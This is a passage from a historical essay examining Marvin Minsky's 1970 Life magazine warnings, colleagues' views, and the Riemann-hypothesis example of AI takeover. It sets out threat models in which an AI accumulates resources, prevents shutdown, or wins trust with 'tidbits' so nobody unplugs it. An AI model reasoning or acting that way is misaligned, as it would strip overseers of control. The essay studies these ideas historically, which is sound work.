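However, this depends on how people build it. In the example, ethics is an extra check on a machine whose real goal is something else. If the welfare of people were part of the goal itself, a plan that ignored it would score badly, and the machine would have no reason to choose it. So the step is plausible for one natural design, and the article gives no reason to think it holds for every design. (Writing human welfare into the goal would bring back Minsky's difficulty of saying what it is.)

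A simpler solution might be to keep the test on a separate computer that the main one can't alter. That could work for one machine, but the article next discusses machines that build other machines.

### The spiral, and keeping watch on it

The men at Project MAC reasoned that once a computer could program a computer, another would follow "in fairly short order" that could design and build a machine vastly more complex and intelligent than itself, "and so on indefinitely". Darrach then quoted Minsky: "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control."

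This is a problem for the engineer's solution, because a protected test on the original computer would not restrain its successor unless the original built the same protection into it. People would have to trust each machine to pass on a restraint that it might leave out of the next design, and they would understand each new machine less well than the last.

As a prediction, the spiral is weaker than Good's 1965 version, which started with a machine already better than people at engineering. The Project MAC version starts with a computer that can program a computer, which, according to the article, Lederberg and Feigenbaum were already developing. But writing chemistry programs from general rules is a long way from designing a better computer, and building that computer would also require factories. In 1966 Minsky had set a higher threshold, a program with some understanding of how it solved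 problems. If he accepted the reasoning that Darrach credited to his group, he had become more optimistic about this too. Either way, the article gives no argument for "fairly short order".

Darrach conceded that people could check on what computers were doing, but wrote that the larger ones were difficult to monitor "even now" and that future ones might be far too complex to follow. The transcription on Cyberneticzoo's page has "men know" instead of "even now", which loses the claim about the machines of 1970.

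The difficulty is real, and it resembles Minsky's own point in 1961 that a programmer might not understand the limits of a system he had set going. Still, people can often judge a machine by its results. A finance minister can notice that the price of bread has doubled without reading the program. This works poorly when the first bad result is a catastrophe, as it might be with a computer in charge of nuclear defences. So the failure of monitoring matters most where mistakes are hardest to reverse, and less in the ordinary running of an economy.

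### Why not unplug it?

Darrach himself raised the natural objection, that people could switch the machine off, and quoted two replies from Minsky. One was that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy "is like cutting off its food supply". The other was that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI, and with the American system off "they would have us at their mercy".

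The comparison with food shows that switching off a computer would be very disruptive but still possible. If people knew for certain that the computer was about to destroy them, they would accept almost any amount of disorder to stop it. But they would rarely know this. More likely, some officials would suspect that something was wrong while others pointed out that the trains were running and the shops were full. They would disagree about whether switching it off would help, but they would know that it would cause immediate damage. Minsky's reply is strong here because a government could easily go on waiting until it was too late.

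It also assumes that the country has kept nothing in reserve. A government that maintained an older system, or enough trained people to run essential services badly for a few months, could manage with the computer turned off. Keeping such a reserve would cost money and look wasteful in years when nothing went wrong, but it is a practical answer to the objection, and the article does not discuss it.

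The Russian reply adds a problem that spare systems at home might not fix, because a country that could survive the disorder might still fear what an enemy would do in the meantime. The enemy would need only working armed forces while American defences were down, not a superior computer. The three-year lag is somewhat reassuring, since it would give the Americans some time to repair their system before the Russians had one as good. Soviet leaders with a suspect computer would be equally afraid to switch it off, so each side would have some reason to want an agreement with the other, though nobody in the article suggests one.

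In both replies, people leave the computer on because they are afraid of what will happen if they turn it off. The computer does not need to defend itself by hiding its plug, threatening anyone or copying itself to another machine. A country could reach this position with machines much less intelligent than a person, so the replies are harder to dismiss as science fiction than the forecast at the start of the article.

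### The pets line in its place

Right after the unplugging passage, Darrach wrote that Minsky and Papert believed people would have to solve the problem of computer control before putting computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. Otherwise, he wrote, a computer directing the economy or nuclear defences might put efficiency above ethics and destroy the social order, or humanity itself.

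Minsky then says, "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back." He adds that people would survive "at their sufferance", and finishes, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

In this position the line is conditional. It describes what could follow if people handed essential systems to computers without first solving the control problem, and the computers then gained control. Minsky gave no probability or date for this. Being kept as pets is also the lucky outcome, so the line is not his prediction of what life with intelligent machines would be like. He used it as a reason to work on control first.

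Common excerpts lose this. *This week in The History of AI*, a web feature by AIWS, gives the forecast of three to eight years and then reports that Minsky "further added" the remark about pets, as though he had said one right after the other. It does present the remark as a warning. In American Heritage's version, which is attached to his 1967 forecast, Minsky says that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". This version drops the condition, adds a date and rules out the lucky outcome.

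The recommendation to solve control first does not appear in the 1966 article, where Minsky mentioned control and then set it aside. If Minsky made this recommendation, it would be the most useful thing he said on the subject in these years, but the Life article only paraphrases it and does not describe what a solution would look like. The passage about overruled instructions even casts doubt on whether rules written into a program could be a solution. A reader could reasonably conclude that computers should never run essential systems, but neither Minsky nor Papert says that in the article.

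### The argument without the timetable

After the opening forecast, no step in the argument includes a date. Even if the machine with average human intelligence took a century to arrive, competition would still push governments and companies to hand decisions to computers. It would still be hard to say what human interests are, and switching off an essential system would still do damage. The failure of Minsky's forecast therefore does not refute these steps.

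If a machine went from average to incalculable powers within a year, people might get no second chance to correct a mistake in its instructions. If the same growth took decades, they would probably see smaller failures first and could learn from them. The sudden danger depends on rapid growth, which the article supports less than any other part of its argument. The deadline matters too, because solving the control problem before 1973 would have meant solving it in three years, and Darrach described nobody working on it.

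The short timetable also fits badly with the rest of the argument. Handing over an economy, an army and a diplomatic service takes a long time, because officials have to come to trust the computers and then forget how to manage without them. A machine that appeared in 1973 and reached genius level months later would arrive before much of this had happened, so people could unplug it with little disruption. To be dangerous so early, it would have to seize control by its own cleverness, and nobody in the article explains how. The case for gradual loss of control is more convincing if such a machine arrives later than Minsky predicted.

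### "And why not?"

The people at Project MAC told Darrach that even without a catastrophe, a machine more intelligent than humans would be a severe shock to people's sense of their own worth. Darrach asked Minsky whether the human brain was outmoded and whether evolution in circuits had replaced evolution in living tissue. Minsky replied, "And why not?" and said the brain was only a computer that "happens to be made out of meat".

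This is consistent with the warning, because someone can believe that machines will surpass the brain, and even welcome it, while objecting to being at their mercy. But it shows that Minsky did not think human superiority was worth protecting for its own sake, which fits his aside in 1966 about whether people would want to keep control. Ross Quillian, a computer memory researcher Darrach turned to for reassurance, went further and put his loyalty to intelligence above his loyalty to people.

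Darrach made Minsky sound more troubled than this. He quoted Minsky as saying he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon of the danger, and wrote that he could tell from the eyes of men like Minsky that they were "haunted by what they have done". This was Darrach's impression, and a few sentences earlier he had noted that Minsky was smiling.

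## Whether Minsky said what Life printed

Minsky later complained that *Life* had misquoted him. Without a recording of the conversation or Darrach's notes, readers can't confirm what he said, but they can check Darrach's account of Shakey against what the robot's builders wrote and compare the opinions he credited to Minsky with those Minsky published.

### The complaint

Later writers usually repeat Minsky's complaint as a general statement that Life misquoted him, without a date, a list of the sentences he rejected or the words he would have accepted instead. The complaint tends to appear beside the forecast of three to eight years, so the forecast is its more likely target. It is weak evidence about the pets line in either direction, because a general claim of misquotation doesn't show which of the printed sentences he rejected.

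"Misquoted" can also mean different things. Darrach might have made the words up, cut a long answer to its most exciting sentence, left out a condition, or printed a joke as a serious prediction. In every case but the first, Minsky would have said something like what Life printed.

*Life* may have dropped a condition from Minsky's forecast. In 1966 he had blamed the programs' limits partly on shortages of people, time and computer capacity, so he might well have told a reporter what the field could do in three to eight years if it had enough of all three. Without that condition, the forecast would be roughly what *Life* printed, and Minsky could sincerely object to it even though most of the words were his.

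Minsky also had a reason to disown the forecast, because its last date passed in 1978 without any such machine. The pets line has no date, so he had less to gain by denying it. His complaint may still be true, but a denial from the weeks when Darrach still had his notes would be much stronger evidence than one made after 1978 by Minsky, who admitted that his memory was treacherous.

Other people who knew the field disliked the publicity too. In *Machines Who Think*, an early history of AI, McCorduck wrote that Shakey had rolled into "the hearts and fears of millions" thanks to "some scurrilous publicity", by which she very probably meant Darrach's article. Peter Hart, who had worked on the robot, was milder in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017). He wrote that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit", citing the article's subtitle about a machine with a mind of its own. Both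 were complaining about how Darrach presented a robot, and neither accused him here of inventing Minsky's words. Their complaints are still a good reason to check how well he reported what he saw.

### What Darrach got right about Shakey

The ramp task at the centre of the article was real. According to Nilsson (2010), who helped to build Shakey and later wrote a history of AI, his colleague Stephen Coles wanted to give the robot a problem it could only solve indirectly, like the puzzle in which a monkey has to push a box under some bananas to reach them. Coles's version used a ramp and a platform. Shakey solved it, and SRI described the experiment in a report of November 1969, a year before the *Life* article.

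Darrach also named the project's leaders correctly and listed a camera, a range finder and touch sensors, all of which Shakey had. The scientist who told him that the robot guided itself "by watching the baseboards" was simplifying only slightly. Shakey normally estimated its position by counting the turns of its wheels. It corrected the small errors that built up by finding a landmark such as the corner of a room, where a dark baseboard made the edge of the floor easy to see. According to Hart, the team welcomed virtually any interested visitor, so a journalist getting a tour is not suspicious.

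### What he exaggerated

Darrach wrote that Shakey rolled down a corridor at "about four miles an hour" while he and his guide hurried to keep up. Edward Feigenbaum, in the retrospective by Kuipers and colleagues, remembered the robot in SRI's film as working "slowly and laboriously". He guessed that it never travelled a full kilometre during the whole experiment. At four miles an hour, it would have covered that distance in just over nine minutes. A short dash at that speed is not impossible, but the Stanford Cart, another experimental vehicle of the period, managed only about 0.8 miles an hour when following a white line under controlled lighting.

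In the article, Shakey also thinks too fast, staring at the platform for about five seconds before going to fetch the ramp. Nilsson writes that SRI's new planning program, from about 1970, needed around two minutes to plan six or so actions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the ramp problem takes fewer actions and the robot first solved it with older software, but the five-second pause still looks like something added for the story.

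Shakey operated in a set of specially prepared "rooms", whereas Darrach's readers would have imagined it roaming an ordinary office building and looking in at each open door. The rooms had low walls that the researchers, but not the robot, could see over. The researchers had painted the objects in shades of red that looked dark to the camera and bright to the laser range finder. Even there, Nilsson wrote, the robot's vision was "quite primitive and subject to many errors". It often merged two walls that met at a corner, and it could mistake a shadow or a reflection for an obstacle. Darrach wrote that Shakey lacked only taste and hearing, which would mean that it could smell, and that its creators could teach it to recognize a familiar face every time by "merely" adding a few equations.

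Darrach's largest exaggeration was about what Shakey might do next. He wrote that, with the right devices and basic instructions, it could travel about the moon for months, gathering rocks and bridging crevices without direction from Earth. In one of their reports, the SRI researchers described the robots of the time as "easily confused" and unable to accept a second problem before finishing the first. *Shakey the Robot*, a page on SRI's website, more soberly credits the robot with tasks that required planning, route-finding and rearranging simple objects.

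Some of the excitement probably came from the researchers. SRI had sought Defense Department money by promising work that would "ultimately" lead to machines for tasks that then seemed to require human intelligence. Hart conceded that Shakey never reached the team's "lofty early goals". So Darrach may have been passing on what enthusiastic scientists told him without asking how much of it worked. That would be poor journalism, but it makes outright invention less likely. If he treated Minsky the same way, the article's wild forecast may be a fairly faithful record of what Minsky said over coffee.

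### A wrong name and a doubtful age

Darrach credited the theory behind computers to "a mathematician named Ronald Turing", who he said had proved 33 years earlier that a computer, like a brain, could process any kind of information. Darrach meant Alan Turing and got the date about right, but he garbled the proof, which did not cover brains. Turing showed that a single machine, given suitable instructions, could do the work of any other machine of its kind, and that there are problems no such machine can solve.

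An AI researcher would have caught the mistake in the name at once, which suggests that nobody in the field read the article before *Life* printed it. If so, Minsky had no chance to correct his quotations.

Darrach's account of the work at Stanford has a similar weakness. He presented Lederberg and Feigenbaum as developing an autonomous computer. Their best-known program was DENDRAL, which McCorduck discussed under applied AI as an assistant to organic chemists. Lederberg may well have hoped for something more ambitious, and Darrach quoted him as wondering whether the computer could program itself, but Darrach described such a machine as already under construction.

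Darrach gave Minsky's age as 42, but Minsky was born on 9 August 1927 and was 43 when the article appeared. The simplest explanation is that they spoke before his birthday. But Darrach also wrote that the nursery-rhyme project had begun "this fall", so he must have learned some things later or updated his draft, and he could easily have copied the age from an old biographical note. The age is only a hint that the interview took place by early August. An interview that summer would leave the forecast at 1973 to 1978, but Darrach would have heard Minsky's words some months before they were printed, which matters if he was relying on memory.

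### How he treated other people's words

Most of the errors so far are in Darrach's own narration, and a reporter who is careless about robots may still quote people accurately. One instruction he quoted can be compared with a record. He wrote that the scientist typed "push the block off the platform", but according to Nilsson, the sentence SRI gave the robot was "Push the box that is on the platform onto the floor." The meaning is the same, but the wording differs. This doesn't prove that Darrach was careless, because the program could translate various simple commands and SRI may have typed a different one on the day he visited. But it is what one would expect if he remembered the sense of the sentence and reconstructed the wording later.

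The magazine's editors were even less careful. They printed Darrach's own words about "computer malice" in large type as a quotation, so anyone who quotes the large type may be quoting something nobody said.

The forecast has some support that the other remarks lack, because Darrach said that he checked it with researchers who knew Minsky before *Life* printed it. By his account, they disputed the dates but did not doubt that Minsky had given them. If Darrach had invented the forecast, he would have been taking a foolish risk by repeating it to Minsky's colleagues, and he would have had little reason to print their doubts. But this evidence again comes only from Darrach.

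One reason to doubt the quotation is that Minsky knew how limited the machines were. He had spent two weeks at SRI in August 1964 as a consultant on the planned robot, and his own group was still struggling to get a machine to find toy blocks. It is hard to believe that he calmly expected a machine to be reading Shakespeare by 1973. But he had known much the same in 1967 and still published a bold forecast. If he already had his later habit of making outrageous remarks, he is more likely to have said these things, but they are less likely to have been his considered opinion.

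### The article beside Minsky's own text

Minsky's article in *Scientific American*'s 1966 issue on computing is the best available check on the opinions in the *Life* quotations, because he published it before there were any quotations to deny. The table compares the two on the points that matter most and adds his 1967 textbook for the date.

| Claim | In Minsky's own text | Known only from Darrach |
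|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | A program with a model of its own workings could improve itself (1966) | The machine would "educate itself" |
| Speed | "A rapid evolutionary process" (1966) | Genius level in a few months, "incalculable" powers a few months later |
| Control | People might or might not keep "some sort of control" (1966) | He was afraid of losing control, and people might never get it back |
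| Date | Hard to say how close (1966); "within a generation" (1967) | Three to eight years |
| Pets | Nothing | The whole remark, including survival at the machines' "sufferance" |

Minsky's own writing supports the general picture well. The 1970 article would not astonish a reader who knew only his 1966 one. *Life* mostly added numbers and feelings. It gave a timescale in months where Minsky had written "rapid", and it expressed fear where he had set aside the question of control in half a sentence.

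A journalist might also easily add or sharpen those details. A magazine writer who hears "rapid" will ask how rapid, and may press until he gets a figure. The scientist may offer a guess, which is then stated in print as confidently as everything else. This could account for both the date and the months.

The agreement between the two articles makes the matching quotations more credible, because it shows that Minsky held those opinions and people usually say what they think. But it is limited evidence, because Darrach could also have read the 1966 article and used it to improve his quotations.

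Darrach could not have taken the replies about switching off the computer from Minsky's 1966 article, because Minsky did not discuss the subject there. One of these replies includes an estimate that the Russians were about three years behind in AI. A reporter who did not know Turing's first name would probably not have made up a figure like that. It sounds like something he heard from a researcher with opinions about Soviet work, and Minsky is the obvious candidate, although Darrach could have mixed up his notes from several interviews.

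No similar evidence supports the pets line. It needs no technical knowledge, so a magazine writer could have thought of it as easily as a computer scientist. American Heritage printed a different pets remark thirty years later but gave no source, so it can't corroborate this one. The best argument that Minsky said the line is that it sounds like a man who enjoyed shocking people, and that Darrach's quotations from him sound like Minsky throughout the article. That is a judgement of style, and other readers may reasonably disagree.

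Minsky may not have said the three sentences that end with the pets together, either. Magazine writers often join remarks from different parts of a conversation. If Darrach did so here, Minsky may have made the pets remark as a joke about something else, and the grim sentences before it would have changed its tone. Darrach noted that Minsky was smiling after his reply about the brain being made of meat, but recorded no expression for the pets remark.

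### Verdicts

The grades below concern whether Minsky told Darrach something close to each remark. The exact wording is uncertain in every case.

| Words in *Life* | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is a computer "made out of meat" | Very likely | It fits his published view of minds, and other writers credit him with the phrase "meat machine" |
| "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control" | Likely | He had published the idea of a runaway process; the fear is new |
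| "Man's limited mind may not be able to control such immense mentalities" | Likely | He had raised the same doubt in 1966; the phrasing is florid for him |
| Switching off the system would be like cutting off its food supply, and would leave the country to the Russians | Likely | The detail is specific and sounds like an insider's |
| A machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years | More likely than not | Darrach says he checked it with colleagues, but it conflicts with Minsky's caution in 1966 and is the probable target of his complaint |
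| Genius level a few months later | Uncertain | He had published only "rapid" |
| People might survive as pets | More likely than not | It suits his manner, and he had no obvious reason to disown it, but nothing else supports it |
| He had warned the Pentagon "again and again" | Uncertain | Minsky's published articles from the 1960s contain no such warning |

A writer can safely report the forecast this way: "*Life* magazine quoted Minsky in November 1970 as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. He later said that the magazine had misquoted him." Writing that Minsky predicted human-level AI by 1978 would present a disputed report of his beliefs as fact. A writer who needs an example of his optimism can use the 1967 textbook instead, after finding the passage in the book.

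A safe way to report the pets line is "According to a 1970 article in *Life*, Minsky said that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back, and with luck might be kept as pets." The sentence needs "according to" because Darrach's reporting can't establish for certain that Minsky said this. It needs "if" because even Darrach didn't report Minsky as predicting that computers would get control.

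## What Papert, Fredkin, McCarthy and Quillian said

Readers of *Life* could easily conclude that Minsky was speaking for a whole group of worried researchers. To check this, it helps to separate two opinions that the article does not distinguish. One is the fear of losing control of the machines, and the other is acceptance of succession, a willingness to let machines replace people as the most capable beings on Earth. Someone can look forward to a handover that people choose and still dread one that they don't. Minsky, who later spoke openly in favour of smarter successors, may have held both opinions in 1970.

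| Person | Date | Evidence | Losing control | Succession by machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papert | 1970 | A journalist's paraphrase, shared with Minsky | People must solve the problem first | No view given in *Life* |
| Quillian | 1970 | A journalist's quotation | Conflict is possible | Would accept it, even in a conflict |
| McCarthy | 1974 | His own draft article | A common fear, which sensible design could reduce | Expected machines to enhance people instead |
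| Fredkin | 1963 | His own magazine article | Not part of his forecast | Welcomed it |
| Fredkin | 1979 | An interview printed in a book | Feared it | Thought it would be hard to prevent |

### Papert

Papert ran the laboratory with Minsky, so his opinion would count for nearly as much as Minsky's, but there is little evidence of it. Darrach gave Papert's opinion on control only half a sentence, reporting that he shared Minsky's view that people must solve the problem before computers run essential systems. Papert may have told Darrach this himself, or Minsky may have spoken for both of them, as each was used to doing when running the laboratory. The only words Darrach quoted from Papert were the joke about Mary's lamb.

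The view is also modest, since a person could hold it without expecting computers ever to match human intelligence. It would be good advice even about the computer in an air-traffic control tower. Darrach attributed the fear about the spiral, the remark about pets and the short timetable to Minsky alone. Papert may have been among "the men at Project MAC" who expected computers to design ever better computers, but Darrach didn't name them. *Life* reported Papert as sharing Minsky's concern about control, but the article isn't evidence that he predicted a takeover.

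### Quillian

Darrach ended the *Life* article with a quote from Ross Quillian, a memory researcher he had hoped would cheer him up. He described Quillian as a warm man with a house full of dogs and children, and one of the best-balanced people in the field. Quillian said he hoped that people and "these ultimate machines" could work together without conflict. If they couldn't, people might have to choose sides, and he knew which he would choose: "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise."

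Taken literally, this principle doesn't settle the choice, because people are intelligent life too. It favours the machines only if greater intelligence deserves more loyalty, or if the machines are in the right. But someone siding with people would have said so more directly, and Darrach clearly understood Quillian to mean the machines. If Darrach was right, Quillian went further than Minsky, whose "And why not?" was a reply about people being surpassed and didn't commit him to siding with the machines in a conflict.

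The evidence is a single quotation from Darrach, who has a poor record on exact wording, and it makes a suspiciously neat ending. He also gave no affiliation for Quillian, so the remark is little evidence of opinion at MIT. It suggests that some AI researchers could picture a conflict with machines without taking it as a reason to stop.

### McCarthy's draft of 1974

In May 1974, after about a decade at Stanford, McCarthy drafted an article on AI for general readers, which he might have changed before publication. He began with a sign in his laboratory's car park, "CAUTION, ROBOT VEHICLE", which some people read with hope and others with fear. He wrote that most of the fears were that intelligent machines might prove uncontrollable or would do lasting damage to human pride. His examples included self-driving cars that crash when a central computer breaks down, machines that develop a desire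 to conquer the world, and evil people who might use the machines for conquest.

He disagreed sharply with the timetable in *Life*. He thought that programs with human intelligence were not near, and that nobody could estimate when they would come, because the field almost certainly needed conceptual breakthroughs first. Chess programs had reached a tournament rating of about 1750, while masters start at 2200, and had not improved much for some years. The best Go program lost to "the rankest beginner".

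McCarthy also saw an obstacle to self-improvement. Changing what a program did was so laborious that he compared it to educating people by having brain surgeons reconnect their nerve cells. He wrote that a program "can learn for itself only what it could be told", so a program that its makers could hardly teach would not learn much on its own.

But he agreed with Minsky that machines wouldn't stop at the human level. He thought that once people had a program as intelligent as themselves, they could make it much smarter just by giving it more speed and memory, without the program having to improve itself. Elsewhere in the draft he wrote that faster computers alone would not bring large advances. The two claims are consistent if more speed helps little until somebody has the right program and a great deal afterwards.

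He differed most from the *Life* article on motives. He wrote that people have complicated drives and emotions because they evolved from lower animals, and that they often change their goals and have a sense of their own rights. He saw no advantage in giving machines human motivations or human-like bodies, and thought it better to let them "inhabit computers and answer our questions as best they can". One of the first questions people should ask a very intelligent program, he thought, was what would follow from the various policies they might adopt for using it. He thought people would most likely use AI to enhance human intelligence and individuality, perhaps even by merging with machines. He was not preparing for machines to succeed people, and he did not sound very afraid that they would.

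This is a good answer to people who assume that a clever machine must be ambitious, but it helps less with the danger described in *Life*, where the computer has no wish to rule and overrides its ethical instructions because they are in its way. McCarthy's own requirements for general intelligence make this danger harder to avoid. He wrote that a generally intelligent program must be able to compare two situations and decide "whether it likes one better than another". A machine with preferences about how the world turns out has goals, even if they are nothing like a person's. McCarthy could have replied that a machine built to answer questions needs preferences only about its answers, but he didn't discuss this.

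Asking the machine for policy advice also has the same weakness as Good's proviso, because people would have to trust the machine before they could rely on its advice about whether to trust it. McCarthy never returned to the evil people on his list, who would welcome a machine that obediently answered every question.

McCarthy closed by comparing the discussion to writing a recipe for rabbit stew without knowing how to catch rabbits, since people would have to learn much more about AI before they could face decisions about its use. This is reasonable if they will have time to decide afterwards, but his remark about speed and memory suggests that they might not have long. *Life* reported that Minsky and Papert wanted the control problem solved beforehand. This was the biggest practical difference between them and McCarthy.

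### Fredkin in 1963

Edward Fredkin said more on the subject than any of the others. He joined the US Air Force after dropping out of college, qualified as a fighter pilot and learned to program while working on air defence. Wolfram recounts in his biographical essay *Programmer of the Universe* that Fredkin then founded a computer company, with Minsky and McCarthy as consultants and board members, and became a tenured MIT professor without a degree. He became director of Project MAC in 1971 and served for about three years. The AI Laboratory had already left Project MAC, so he never ran Minsky's group, although the two were close friends. He was also not yet director when Darrach wrote about "the men at Project MAC".

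His first statement on the subject closes his 1963 survey of time-sharing in the computing magazine Computers and Automation. Under the heading "The Big Picture of the Far Future", he suggested that AI was the next step in evolution. He wrote that people would seem as primitive beside what was coming as the first creature to crawl out of the ocean was beside a sabre-toothed tiger. He thought people should be proud that they could use their intellect to work on the next step, instead of merely passing on their genes. He reported that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had also arrived at artificial intelligence when he tried to guess what species would evolve from mankind.

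Fredkin accepted that human intellectual skills would no longer be very useful for solving problems after the "ascendency of A.I." But he thought it would be a pity if humanity stopped being the dominant species without ever having used its full creativity. He therefore wanted people to work in close partnership with computers first, as Licklider had proposed, and to create AI from there. He did not discuss whether people would be able to control AI or how it might treat them.

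This is a very clear acceptance of succession, and ARPA had paid for part of the research behind the article. But the argument is weak, because calling something the next step in evolution does not make it good for the creatures that came before. The sabre-toothed tiger is extinct, even though he uses it as an example of an advanced animal.

### Fredkin's fears

By the time McCorduck interviewed him for *Machines Who Think* (1979), Fredkin was worried. He now expected machines with "independent goals" to appear eventually, no matter what people did. He said there might be some way to postpone this or even avoid it, but he didn't know of one. He also thought it would be very hard to keep "a machine that's a million times smarter than you" as a slave.

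Someone who agreed with McCarthy would ask where the independent goals come from, and the printed remarks contain no answer. Fredkin's point about slavery is easier to defend. A master has to understand roughly what a servant is doing to notice disobedience, and Fredkin thought people would be unable even to follow the machines' conversation. He imagined two of them, Sam and George, talking over a very fast connection. If you knock on Sam and ask what they are talking about, the best he can tell you is "Things in general," because before you have finished the question he has probably said more to George than all the people who have ever lived have said to one another.

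This is a wild exaggeration. A machine that talked a million times faster than a person would get through about 23 days of human conversation in two seconds, far less than all of human history. But that is enough for his argument, because a supervisor who misses three weeks of discussion every time he asks a question can do little supervising.

Fredkin also had an answer to the suggestion that people could pull the plug. In *Life*, Minsky said that people would be afraid to switch off a system they depended on. Fredkin thought that a sufficiently smart machine would make sure nobody wanted to switch it off. Whatever its real motives, it could "toss us a few tidbits", such as a cure for some disease, and the people in charge would see only a helpful machine. This undermines McCarthy's question-answering program, because its useful answers would persuade people to leave it running.

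He was afraid of the builders too. He said he could buy a machine for five dollars that was better than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier. That is a millionfold fall in price, or a halving every year for twenty years. If prices kept falling at that rate, a newspaper boy would be able to afford the hardware for AI, and some "mad genius" might build one in private. But a large laboratory could buy far more hardware at the same prices, so the genius would get there first only if the missing ingredient was an idea, as McCarthy thought in 1974.

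McCorduck recalled another of Fredkin's remarks forty years later in *This Could Be Important* (2019), a memoir of her life among AI researchers. She wrote that he had expected mature AIs to find humans dull and said that maybe they would keep us as pets. The boredom fits the story of Sam and George. If she remembered correctly, the pets idea was circulating at MIT in the 1970s, which makes it slightly more believable that Minsky used it with Darrach. But Fredkin could equally have picked it up from *Life*, and McCorduck might have attributed a famous line to the wrong friend.

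### Why he did not want to stop

Fredkin thought the reasonable course was to build AI anyway, but under better arrangements and in a way that promised to be best for all of society. He told McCorduck that nobody could license computers, and that only making the use of electricity a capital offence, suddenly and worldwide, might prevent AI. He therefore thought that Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT colleague who wanted limits on what computers did, was asking for the impossible. If responsible people gave up the work, Fredkin argued, the Russians or a lone scientist in the mountains of Ecuador would carry on, and only another AI would be able to find the scientist.

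An international laboratory would be one way to do that, since a shared project gives each country less reason to race the others. In August 1984 Fredkin wrote to McCarthy about a possible meeting of Western and Soviet-bloc AI researchers in Bratislava, where they would discuss an international centre for AI research, among other subjects. But he offered the meeting as a response to Soviet concessions, such as letting a dissident scientist emigrate, and did not mention dangerous machines. The letter therefore shows that he pursued international cooperation on AI, but it is poor evidence that safety was his reason.

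A shared laboratory would also solve only part of the problem he had described. He warned that if the breakthrough came at Stanford, the Stanford laboratory might suddenly have immense power. This warning assumes the laboratory can direct its machine, at least for a while. If people can't keep a much smarter machine as a servant, an international team will lose control of it just as a national one would. His proposal makes most sense if the builders choose the machine's first goals and those goals last, but he would have needed to argue for that.

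Fredkin's behaviour was consistent with his advice. Wolfram recounts that in 1980 Fredkin offered a $100,000 prize for the first computer to beat a world chess champion, which the makers of IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997. Fredkin also took other catastrophes seriously, and in 1970 he bought a Caribbean island that he believed nuclear fallout would not reach.

### How his colleagues took it

Fredkin told McCorduck that he could not persuade anyone else in the field "to worry this way", which is hard to reconcile with the haunted men in Darrach's article. He was probably exaggerating a little, since Minsky told McCorduck for the same book that a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI would be "a huge disaster some day". But Minsky wanted a few people to think about an open question, while Fredkin believed that once machines became smart, they might make in hours the progress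 that had taken human society tens of thousands of years.

Fredkin said his colleagues got annoyed when he raised the subject. Some told him to wait until it was more obvious that AI was coming, which he thought would be too late. Others said he was right but that mentioning it would be "a great disservice to the world". He did not name any of them. If he reported their views accurately, some AI researchers in the 1970s were more worried than their publications suggest.

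## The Riemann hypothesis example

Writers also credit Minsky with an example in which the computer only does mathematics, unlike the computers in *Life*'s warning, which ran economies and armies. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give it one sentence in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook, writing that Minsky "once suggested" that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might seize the whole planet's resources to build better supercomputers. Wikipedia's biography of Minsky quotes that sentence in a footnote.

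The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from an easily described set, lies on one particular line in the complex plane. If true, it would tightly limit the irregularities in the distribution of prime numbers. Few requests seem more harmless than asking for a proof. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* reports that mathematicians at a Harvard workshop in October 2024 agreed that it made no difference whether a human or a computer solved their favourite open problem, because they just wanted to read the proof. Any danger would have to come from what the machine does to get one.

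### From a proof to the planet's resources

Suppose the program scores one point for settling the hypothesis and nothing for anything else, and can make plans about the world as well as about numbers. The percentages below are invented.

1. The program estimates that it has a 20% chance of finding a proof on its present computer.
2. It works out that a thousand more computers would raise the chance to 30%, and that all the computers the Earth could supply would raise it to 90%. Getting computers is now part of doing mathematics.
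3. Other people own the computers, the power stations and the metal. Their needs don't affect the score, so the program has no reason to leave them anything it could use.
4. The owners would object, and if they switched the program off, its chance of a proof would fall to zero. It therefore prefers plans in which they can't.

Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* explains such cases by distinguishing final goals, which an agent values for themselves, from instrumental goals, which it values only as a means. The proof is the program's final goal, and control of the Earth is an instrumental one. The program isn't hostile to people, just as *Life* had denied any "computer malice", and it is doing exactly what its makers asked.

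The program might never have enough computers. In blind search of the kind Minsky described in his 1961 paper, even a huge increase in computing power lets a program search only a few steps further, so a program that searches this way always needs more hardware. If it instead looks for a counterexample by checking the zeros one at a time, and the hypothesis is true, it will never finish, because there are infinitely many zeros. Even once it has a proof, it could keep using computers to look for a mistake, if its score depends on how certain it is.

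The best reason to doubt this comes from the same paper, where Minsky showed that breaking a problem into parts can save far more work than any amount of hardware. A program clever enough to outwit the human race might also be able to find the proof on the computer it started with. We can't tell whether it would, because nobody knows how hard the proof is, and the program could look for better ideas and more computers at the same time.

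The example also requires a very unusual mathematics program. An ordinary theorem prover can only write down the next line of a proof, so it can't buy a computer or seize a power station. To pose this danger, a program would need information about power stations and people, and some way to affect them, such as a network connection or a bank account. Such a program would be a general planner that happens to have a mathematical goal. Limiting mathematics programs to information about mathematics would be a good safeguard, but people would have a reason to abandon it if they found that a program with wider knowledge did better mathematics.

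The program's makers could also add a limit, such as "use only this computer, and stop on Friday". This would remove most of the program's reason for taking over the Earth, but the limit would have to rule out every way around it. A program confined to one computer might persuade a thousand mathematicians to run calculations on theirs. The makers would again have to try to state in advance everything that people care about, the difficulty that Minsky raised in 1970, according to Darrach.

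Minsky's theory of mind suggests another objection. He thought a mind was made of many parts that pull in different directions, and in an interview for Web of Stories he compared people to "committees of competing interests". He disliked single-mindedness so much that, according to Horgan's profile for Scientific American, he called liking something very much "a kind of brain cancer", because it meant that one small part of the mind had turned off all the others. On this view, a program whose only goal is to prove one theorem might be too narrow to be intelligent. But a mind can have many competing methods and still have only one final goal, just as an army's engineers, cooks and spies can disagree about methods while all wanting the same side to win. So the theory may explain why the Riemann program is unlike a person, but it doesn't show that nobody could build one.

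### Who said it, and when

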